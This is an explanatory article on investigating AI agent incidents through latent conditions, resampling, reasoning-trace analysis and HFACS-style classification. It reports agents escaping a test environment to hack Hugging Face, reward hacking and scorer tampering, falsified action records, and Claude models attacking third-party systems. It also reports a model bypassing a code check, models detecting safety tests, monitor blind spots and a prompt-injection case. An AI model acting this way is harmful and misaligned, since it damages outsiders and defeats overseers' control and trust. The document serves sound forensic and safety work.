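# Investigating AI agent incidents by tracing latent conditions in specifications, training and permissions

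## Latent conditions and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running code, editing files, sending messages and using accounts that people have given it. Investigators of aviation, rail and industrial accidents distinguish active failures from latent conditions, and the same distinction works for harm done by agents. An active failure is the harmful act or error closest in time to the incident, such as an agent's delete command. A latent condition is a flaw that was present before the incident, often for a long time, and does no harm until other circumstances combine with it.

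In a kitchen fire that starts when someone leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove to answer the door, leaving the pan is the active failure. The smoke alarm in the hall has had no battery since the spring, when a tenant removed it because the alarm went off whenever anyone made toast. The missing battery is a latent condition, and it hurt nobody for months. Scolding the cook may make them more careful for a while, but the next distracted person will still have no alarm. If someone replaces the battery without moving the alarm away from the toaster, it will probably be removed again.

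### Reason's account of accidents

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the distinction its usual form. The chapter *Latent errors and systems disasters* in his book *Human Error* (1990) contrasts errors that have almost immediate effects with errors whose consequences may lie dormant for years. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason asked why major accidents keep happening to technologies that have so many safeguards.

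Reason argues that pilots, train drivers and control-room staff commit the active failures, while the latent ones mostly come from people far from the scene, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance crews. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes front-line staff as "the inheritors of system defects". His book puts it more bluntly, describing the operator's part as "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew" (quoted in *Perspectives on Human Error*).

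One of his cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. The open doors were the active failure. But the crew was overworked and too small, managers were pressing for a punctual arrival at Dover, and the ship was nose-down because the dock was unsuitable and the tide was unusually high. The tide was a local trigger, while the problems with staffing, the schedule and the dock were latent conditions that existed before the voyage.

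Reason also cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which assigned 387 root causes to 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. He put the share of causes initiated by operators at about 8 per cent. That matches the product of two figures in the analysis, which classed 52 per cent of all causes as human performance problems and 16 per cent of those problems as failures to follow procedures. The data are decent evidence that designers and managers contribute to such events, but they only weakly support any particular ratio because they cover one industry over two years and any such count depends on how far back each analyst chose to look.

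Reason's best-known picture grew out of a diagram in the 1990 article, which showed an organisation as five planes standing one behind another: decision makers, line management, the preconditions for work (reliable equipment, skilled and alert people), the work itself, and the defences. A defence is anything meant to stop an error from becoming harm, such as a confirmation step, a filter or a backup. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors that shares its main title with the book, shows the layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the error. Harm occurs when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes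 this as a chain-of-event model, and the main objection to it starts from that classification.

The old flaws matter so much in this picture because they can disable several defences at once. If three defences fail independently and each misses one error in ten, one error in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a decision made last year, perhaps to save money, switched off two of the three without anyone noticing, one error in ten gets through, even though people at the front line make no more errors than before.

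In 1990 Reason wrote of latent "failures", but by 2000 he preferred "conditions", and he pointed out that the decisions behind them need not have been mistaken. He wrote that latent conditions can provoke errors, as time pressure and understaffing do, or create lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as an alarm that no one trusts or a procedure that no one can follow. People can look for both kinds of problem in advance, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to predict.

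In 1990 he compared latent failures to pathogens resident in the body, but in the same article he called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory". He wrote that it would come to nothing if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, for one set of accident circumstances in one system. The same test is fair for work on AI agents, because a flaw that investigators can identify only after the damage does little to prevent the next incident.

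### Where a flaw can sit in an agent

In an AI incident, the agent has the role that Reason gave the operator. It commits the active failure, and it inherits defects from the people who built and deployed it. An agent inherits more than a pilot does, because its developer's choices also shape its habits, whereas an airline does not create a pilot's temperament. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the methods that aviation uses for human error to the components of an agent. Most of the examples below come from that paper.

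The central part of an agent is the model, a neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text, including requests to use a tool. Training uses data, feedback from people or other AI systems, and a learning method to set the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A latent condition in training might be feedback that rewards the wrong thing. For example, users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter. That tendency is then a latent condition in the model itself, and it may not show until a particular situation triggers it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have caused this in combination. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw of this kind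 recurs in every agent that runs on it.

The system prompt is text written by a developer that precedes every use of the agent in a given product and sets the model's role and limits. A bad line in it can affect the agent's behaviour in situations its writer never considered. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, directed a specific response on one political topic, and Grok began raising alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A prompt can also cause harm by giving the model too little information about its situation. The system prompt, the task and the developer's general written rules of behaviour together make up the specification, which defines what an agent should do and within what limits.

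The scaffolding is the code around the model that builds its inputs, runs its tool calls and checks its outputs. A coding agent can leave a bug in place simply because the scaffolding didn't pass on all of the terminal's error messages. Scaffolding often includes defences too, such as a scanner that checks tools for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent will read. If the scanner misses some injections, that gap is a hole in a slice of Reason's Swiss cheese model, and it can stay open as long as nobody tries an attack.

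An agent acts through tools such as a browser, a programming environment or a company's order database. These can be unavailable, outdated, insecure or hard for the agent to observe. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that normally looks up a buyer's order history. When a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead, and the customer has no way to tell that the lookup failed.

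Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that determine what an agent's tools can reach. Credentials, accounts, tools and the rules for granting them make up the permission structure. Excess access is perhaps the plainest latent condition, since it does no harm while the agent behaves as its user hoped. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed the system in ways the user had not intended and left the machine unusable.

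The last part is the human overseers, who approve actions, read logs and respond to alarms. Reason observed in 1990 that cheap computing had left operators "increasingly remote from the processes that they nominally govern", with little to do but monitor, and that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people in charge of it. An overseer who arrives each morning to several thousand steps of agent activity to review is in much the same position. Latent conditions in oversight include an alert that has been wrong so often that staff ignore it, an approval button that people press by reflex, and a rota on which nobody has clear authority to stop a run.

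### Three meanings of "policy"

People discussing AI incidents use the word "policy" for three different things, so a finding of "policy failure" is useless unless it specifies which one failed.

A developer's policy may be its written rules for the model, such as what the model should refuse, when it should ask before acting and whose instructions take priority. These rules belong to the specification. An organisation's policy may instead be its rules for staff, such as who may give an agent access to live data or when an on-call engineer must halt a test. In machine learning, a policy is the behaviour that a trained system actually has. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training produces this policy without anyone writing it down, and people learn about it by watching what the model does.

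An agent that deletes a customer database may have had written rules requiring it to ask for confirmation before any deletion. Someone may have given it a password for the live system even though staff rules prohibited this. The model may also have had a tendency to delete without asking in, say, three runs out of a hundred. All of these can be true at once, and each needs a different repair. Rewriting the model's rules does not revoke the password, and even a clear rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it, because the tendency to delete without asking is in the model's weights.

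### Incident, hazard and near miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems "directly or indirectly" cause harm, whether through the way people built them, the way people used them or a malfunction. The OECD lists four sorts of harm:

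- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event, a run of events or a circumstance an AI hazard when it "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The words "directly or indirectly" let in harm that arrives through a long series of steps, and "circumstance" matters just as much, since it means a hazard need not be something that happened. A live password in an agent's reach can be a hazard while the agent sits idle, so many latent conditions are hazards in the OECD's sense. (Laws on AI set their own, narrower thresholds for a "serious" incident.)

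"Near miss" is an older term from safety practice for an event in which a harmful sequence began but a defence, or luck, stopped it before anyone was harmed. An example is an agent issuing a delete command against a live database and failing because its connection has dropped. Under the OECD's wording, this would count as a hazard, though an informative kind. Reason grouped near misses with what he called "free lessons", and thought that an organisation that did not analyse them in detail could not know the limits of safe operation until it had crossed them.

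### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to its later technical report, they got beyond their test environment from 8 July and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. The agents had taken credentials and four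 private code repositories. Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content they accessed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases, the earliest from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January. In each case, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise with a prompt that wrongly said it had no internet access, and it attacked outsiders' real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of production data and deleted a user account. Claude Mythos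 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it recognised the company as real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

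## Reconstructing what an agent did and testing why

In September 2026, Anthropic changed the explanation it had given in July for its first three incidents. The transcripts were the same, but in the meantime its researchers had checked the models' written reasoning against other evidence and rerun parts of the incidents with details altered. Such work is possible only if someone has kept the right records.

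### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues group the useful records into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They match each record to the kinds of cause it can reveal. These are system factors, which come from how people built and trained the agent; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools or a web page the agent read; and cognitive errors, in which the agent failed to notice, understand, decide or act properly.

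Ezell and colleagues want an activity log of every input and output for each component of the agent, since a log of the model alone would omit anything the scaffolding removed before it reached the model. System prompts and scaffolding logs help identify system factors, while the user's prompt and outside material help identify contextual ones. The reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out what to do) and the record of the model's responses and actions can provide evidence of both kinds of factor and of cognitive errors. An investigator is unlikely to be able to diagnose a cognitive error without them.

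System documentation covers the exact model version, the training methods and a log of changes to the model and its scaffolding. It mostly reveals system factors. If an agent began misbehaving the week after an update, investigators would naturally check the change log. Random seeds, the temperature setting (which controls how much a model's output varies between runs) and access to the model itself are useful mainly for reconstructing what the agent did.

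Information about tools reveals contextual factors. It includes each tool's version, its errors, how the agent got access to it, and its state before, during and after use. Some of this is missing from the activity log. For example, browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show how missing records limit an investigation. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. A developer would fix those two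 faults differently, and the reasoning traces might have shown which one occurred.

Records also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing. These limits protect privacy, and Ezell and colleagues accept them as a starting point, with longer storage for agents that handle money or do other risky work. But latent conditions can be old. If Anthropic had kept its evaluation transcripts for only 30 days, nobody could have used them in August to find an incident from January.

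Investigators looking for latent conditions should also search beyond the day of the incident. *FALC* (2026), a model of the AI life cycle for forensic use, does not put the stages of development and use in a fixed order, because developers revisit, interleave and skip them. It advises investigators to look for artefacts from every stage, not only the one in which the suspected crime occurred.

### Searching for further cases

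Investigators can't tell from a single run whether a flaw is rare or routine, so they look for similar runs. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, it had AI agents do the searching. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the one from the January incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

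It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

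This is decent evidence against a large hidden group of similar cases, though weaker than the size of the scan suggests, because four known incidents are a small test. If the scan caught half of such incidents, it would find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), so a scan that bad is unlikely. A scan that caught 80 per cent would find all four 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴) and still miss one incident in five. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, which makes them an easier test than unknown cases would be.

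### Reading reasoning traces

In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently attacked real systems in the belief that these were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It relied on the models' traces, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

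For Claude Opus 4.7, closer reading was enough to show that the simulation explanation did not fit. The model had written that the website and its 433 users were real. It had also assumed, almost without question, that the site was a permitted target, because the exercise network could reach it and its name nearly matched that of the task's fictional company.

Claude Mythos 5 had kept calling its surroundings simulated. For comparison, the researchers showed each tool output from the incident by itself to a fresh instance of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1 per cent of its actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and ignored the question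 otherwise.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the fresh instances faced a direct question and the original did not. Still, ignorance alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such a wide gap. The model could recognise the evidence, and something in the accumulated context changed how it interpreted that evidence. The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh instances judged 66 per cent of its evidence to be real, against 31 per cent in its own trace, even though it was debating at the time whether the internet was real.

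Researchers can also cut a transcript off partway and ask the model a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88 per cent of answers. That fell to about 15 per cent within 200 actions and was near zero by the time it published. It was also more forthcoming (27 per cent against 13) when told that its answer was a private note no operator would read. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. Because answers vary this much with timing and wording, both the confessions and the denials are poor evidence of what a model "believed" hours earlier.

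Anthropic also looked beyond what the model wrote, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

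Other research gives similar reasons for caution. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often each written step was causally necessary to the answer. For general-purpose models, the figure was below 18 per cent. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, it was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks but only 24 per cent on medical questions. These were short problems, such as sums and judging the tone of a review, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent that works for 30 hours, though the variation between models and tasks probably does. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers shortened traces, paraphrased them or planted mistakes in them, and also describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

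Automated readers have the same problem as human readers. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions. Given only the messages, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Investigators therefore need the traces to form hypotheses, and some other way to test them.

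*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with their own statements, describes one such test. If a trace presents a factor as decisive, the researcher changes that factor and checks whether the behaviour changes as the trace implies. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real registry would not be acceptable, then went ahead because it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. If that was its reason, clearer signs of a real internet should have stopped it.

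### Resampling an incident

Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in a recorded incident, often with one detail changed, and counting how often it repeats the act. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should blame a failure on something earlier in an agent's history without actually running the altered version. Anthropic's procedure was roughly this:

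1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before the harmful act.
2. Run the model from that point many times with nothing changed, and count how often it goes ahead. This gives the baseline.
3. Change one thing, such as a tool output or an instruction, and run it again.
4. Compare the two rates.

For runs longer than one turn, a second Claude model made up the tool outputs. Another model graded the results.

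Mythos 5 failed the test. When realistic signs such as genuine-looking certificates appeared as it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. The share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Its stated belief therefore had little effect on whether it went ahead. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, it abandoned the original route in every run, although in 22 per cent of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

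Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next turn, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped 40 per cent of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined in depth. This may be the most useful result for anyone designing defences, because it suggests that one warning at the start of a long run will lose its effect.

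Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It engaged the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unmodified reruns. Adding a domain record showing the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67 per cent), as one would expect of a model that already treated the company as real. A banner saying access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 per cent, nearly all of it harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So the behaviour depended on authorisation, and clearer limits would probably have prevented it. Anthropic could not have learned this from its July diagnosis, which would have led it to work on making real systems easier to recognise.

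The internal research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three because it stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of cases. It never stopped when they made the company look fictitious, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. When the instructions offered a penalty-free command for ending an impossible task, the model gave up in every rerun, within four turns of losing its original target. The lack of a usable way to end the task looks like a latent condition, and studying the break-in alone would not have revealed it.

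How worrying 5.5 per cent is depends on whether the model's decisions within a run are independent. If each stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent chance to stop, it would have about a 68 per cent chance of stopping at some point in 200 actions (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions are strongly correlated, so that a run that continues once tends to keep continuing, the chance may stay close to 5.5 per cent however long it runs. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

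### How much a rerun rate can show

Investigators need many reruns because the same model can act differently on the same input. Earlier work on an autonomous agent, cited in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), identified this variability as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Reruns show how a model tends to behave at a given point, but they cannot prove why it behaved as it did during the incident.

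Chance also blurs the rate itself. Suppose that 40 of 50 reruns are harmful. The rate is 80 per cent, and the usual approximation for a 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent. If a changed instruction brings the count down to 35 out of 50, the investigator can't yet conclude that the instruction did anything. A count of zero needs care as well. No harmful runs in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, which is a lot for an agent that a company runs thousands of times a day.

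The formula accounts only for chance, not for grader mistakes or the influence of the recorded transcript, in which the model may already have been misbehaving for hours before the rerun begins. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates, because a badly calibrated grader tends to distort both conditions in the same way.

A transcript can also mislead investigators when they give it to a different model. The newer Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun from the decision point in the Mythos 5 incident, but it almost never declined at the corresponding point in the internal model's incident. In both cases it was continuing another model's work for a single turn, so the results are weak evidence about whether it would have reached that point on its own.

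Anthropic therefore built simulated scenarios and ran each model from the start. In one, the agent was given a hacking exercise it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. By the formula above, the margins of error are roughly six to eight points, so Mythos 5 was clearly worse than the two newer models, but the difference between those two is too small to rank them. Newer models are not always safer, since the older Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 per cent.

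The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear permission. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate a model that makes excuses from one that has spotted a simulation, though a model that can't reliably tell simulations from real situations is dangerous in either case.

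### Testing rival motives in Kimi K2 Thinking

Anthropic's researchers worked backwards from real damage. *Model Incrimination* (2026) practises the same skill on six artificial tasks in which models do something suspicious. Its method is to read the trace for hypotheses, then alter the task to test each one's predictions. An accompanying post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, calls this model forensics. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

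The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They had received conflicting instructions, and the behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

In the post's worked example, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic check for a common class of programming error to a software library, and then to save a small change. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the change. Kimi could fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did in 13 per cent of runs. Its traces included remarks about how much work the fixes would be and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

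| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi is avoiding effort | With fewer errors to fix, it bypasses the check less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the user would object | Allowed to choose how widely a reviewer looks, it picks the narrow option more often after bypassing the check | No such difference appeared |

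The falling rate alone might only mean that Kimi struggled to finish the longer job, but its third-person answers show that it could tell what the right course was. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi has a real disposition towards less effort. The paper relies on agreement between independent experiments like these because nobody can directly observe why a model acts as it does.

The last row is much weaker. Kimi may have recognised the test or found the choice of review confusing. It may also have been willing to take a shortcut but not to hide it, which would still be misalignment by the post's definition. The post reports no substantial evidence of misalignment and adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong. That seems the right level of confidence, because although finding a predicted effect supports the hypothesis, not finding it may only mean that the experiment was badly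 built.

Investigators can already use the firmly established finding that the bypass was a persistent tendency and grew with the amount of tedious work. A developer could look for it in advance by giving the model more tedious work.

### Two accounts of the OpenAI agents' motive

Resampling might have settled a disagreement about the attack on Hugging Face. Small (2026), in *OpenAI shocked the world when its AI agents hacked another company*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation by searching for answers online. This is reward hacking, or seeking a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In its first disclosure, which gmagazine quotes, OpenAI likewise said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test.

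Wijk and colleagues, working for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents instead most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Many already had a general way to produce the answers but worried, mistakenly, that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. The two accounts overlap, because some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted credentials or shared infrastructure. But the accounts suggest different repairs, since keeping answers off the internet would do little about agents that already have them and want to get past the scorer.

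The accounts also draw on different material. OpenAI published its July disclosure one day after connecting its agents to the intrusion. Its later technical report drew on an internal reconstruction of the agents' activity, the METR and Redwood assessment, and advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who validated key findings. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. In some of those transcripts, the agents had falsified records of their own actions, but the investigators saw no case where agents succeeded in changing the underlying source of the transcripts.

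On motive, the METR and Redwood account is the better supported, because it comes from a systematic reading of the agents' reasons for joining. But those reasons are still reasoning traces, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. The natural check would be to rerun the agents with the scoring rules spelled out and see whether fewer joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the model behind most of the activity. By 28 July, OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) reported, the company had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted it from research access. As a way to contain a dangerous model this is easy to defend, but it also put the best witness out of reach. (The terms on which outsiders get access are a separate problem.)

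### What reruns cannot settle

Even if the model is still available, the environment it acted in may not be. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a replay needs at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. If the agent used live outside services, part of that environment was on other people's computers, where data change and accounts close. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the company's system stopped responding partway through. Investigators can have a language model imitate the missing service, as Anthropic did, but the rerun then tests how the agent responds to an imitation, and a small error in the imitation could change what the agent does next.

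Models may also detect that they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a Neo Research experiment that used fictional scenarios threatening a model's goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60 per cent of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17 per cent. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects an investigation, investigators can infer much less from reruns in which it behaves well.

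However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts to it. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose files showed that its main client was using the product to surveil ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model added warnings for investors in 65 per cent of runs, and did so at nearly the same rate whether or not it had remarked that this might be a test. Investigators can easily make the same comparison, but it detects only the suspicions that a model writes down.

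The same experiment shows why a mixture of motives is hard to investigate. Removing the ethical content from the files cut the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 per cent, by far the largest effect of any single change, yet ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. Other changes, such as removing the legal concerns or the risk to investors, each changed the rate by around ten points. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when the researchers removed several of these factors together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only once the stronger reasons were gone, so an investigator who changed one factor at a time would have wrongly ruled out the country.

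## Classifying causes by layer

Traces and reruns can explain a single incident, but investigators need a common set of categories of causes to find out which flaws recur across hundreds. Aviation has the best-known set, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann built it on Reason's Swiss cheese model by naming the kinds of weakness an investigator might find in each layer.

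### HFACS and the Uber crash

HFACS has 19 categories, which Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, sets out in four levels:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; organisational process |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations |
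| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment; technological environment; adverse mental state; adverse physiological state; physical or mental limitations; communication, coordination and planning; fitness for duty |
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations |

Unsafe acts are Reason's active failures, and the three levels above them contain latent conditions. A pilot who is absorbed in the routine of a pre-flight inspection and forgets to check a recent repair has made a skill-based error. In a decision error, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. Violations are deliberate breaches of the rules, classed as routine if people in authority tolerate them and exceptional otherwise.

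An analyst starts from the act and works upwards, looking at each level for whatever made the problem below it more likely. For example, in March 2018, an Uber test car driven by an AI system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The driving software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

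The NTSB's findings fit HFACS quite easily. The operator's failure to watch the road is the unsafe act. The braking design and the operator's complacency about the automation are both preconditions, the first under technological environment and the second as an adverse mental state. Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators goes under supervision, and its poor risk assessment procedures and inadequate safety culture are organisational influences. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's Department of Transportation for insufficient oversight of such tests, which none of the four levels covers. A version of HFACS for mining has a fifth level for outside factors such as government.

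### Whether two analysts code alike

Comparing incidents by category makes sense only if different analysts would choose the same categories. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Ergai asked 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day HFACS course to classify 95 short statements of cause from real accident reports. On average, two coders chose the same level for 85 per cent of the statements. Guessing in proportion to the number of statements that belonged at each level would have produced about 27 per cent agreement, so kappa was (0.85 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.79. For the 19 categories, agreement fell to 69 per cent and kappa to 0.67. Decision error (0.46), planned inappropriate operations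 (0.49) and inadequate supervision (0.51) scored lowest. For one statement, only 22 per cent of the coders chose the most popular category.

Real investigations are harder than this test because investigators must first find the causes, which Ergai's coders were given. Agreement between coders also varies widely in other studies. Li and Harris, in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, coded 523 accidents, with kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 depending on the category. In a 2011 study by Olsen, which Ergai reviews, air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists taught themselves HFACS from a workbook. Within each group, coders agreed on the category only about 35 per cent of the time.

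Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and judged most of the reported agreement between coders acceptable. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when researchers had changed the original framework less. Wiegmann and Shappell invented the framework, and Shappell was also one of Ergai's advisers, so Olsen's poor result deserves some weight. Even so, counts by level seem reasonably reliable when the coders are trained. Counts by category are less reliable, and adapting HFACS to AI could lower agreement because it means changing the framework.

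### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues start from HFACS and similar methods but replace the four levels with system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next and include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Examples are a gap in the training data on a niche subject and a learning method that makes a model forget something crucial while it learns something new.

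Contextual factors depend on the deployment, and the framework divides them into task definition, tools and information. The user's instructions may be vague or conflict with the system prompt, or the agent may have too small a budget to do the job properly. A web page it needs may be false, out of date or behind a paywall.

Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four steps and imagine a coding assistant that is adding card payments to a website:

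- **Observation:** it overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it doesn't grasp what a subscription is, so it never writes the code that bills customers again each month.
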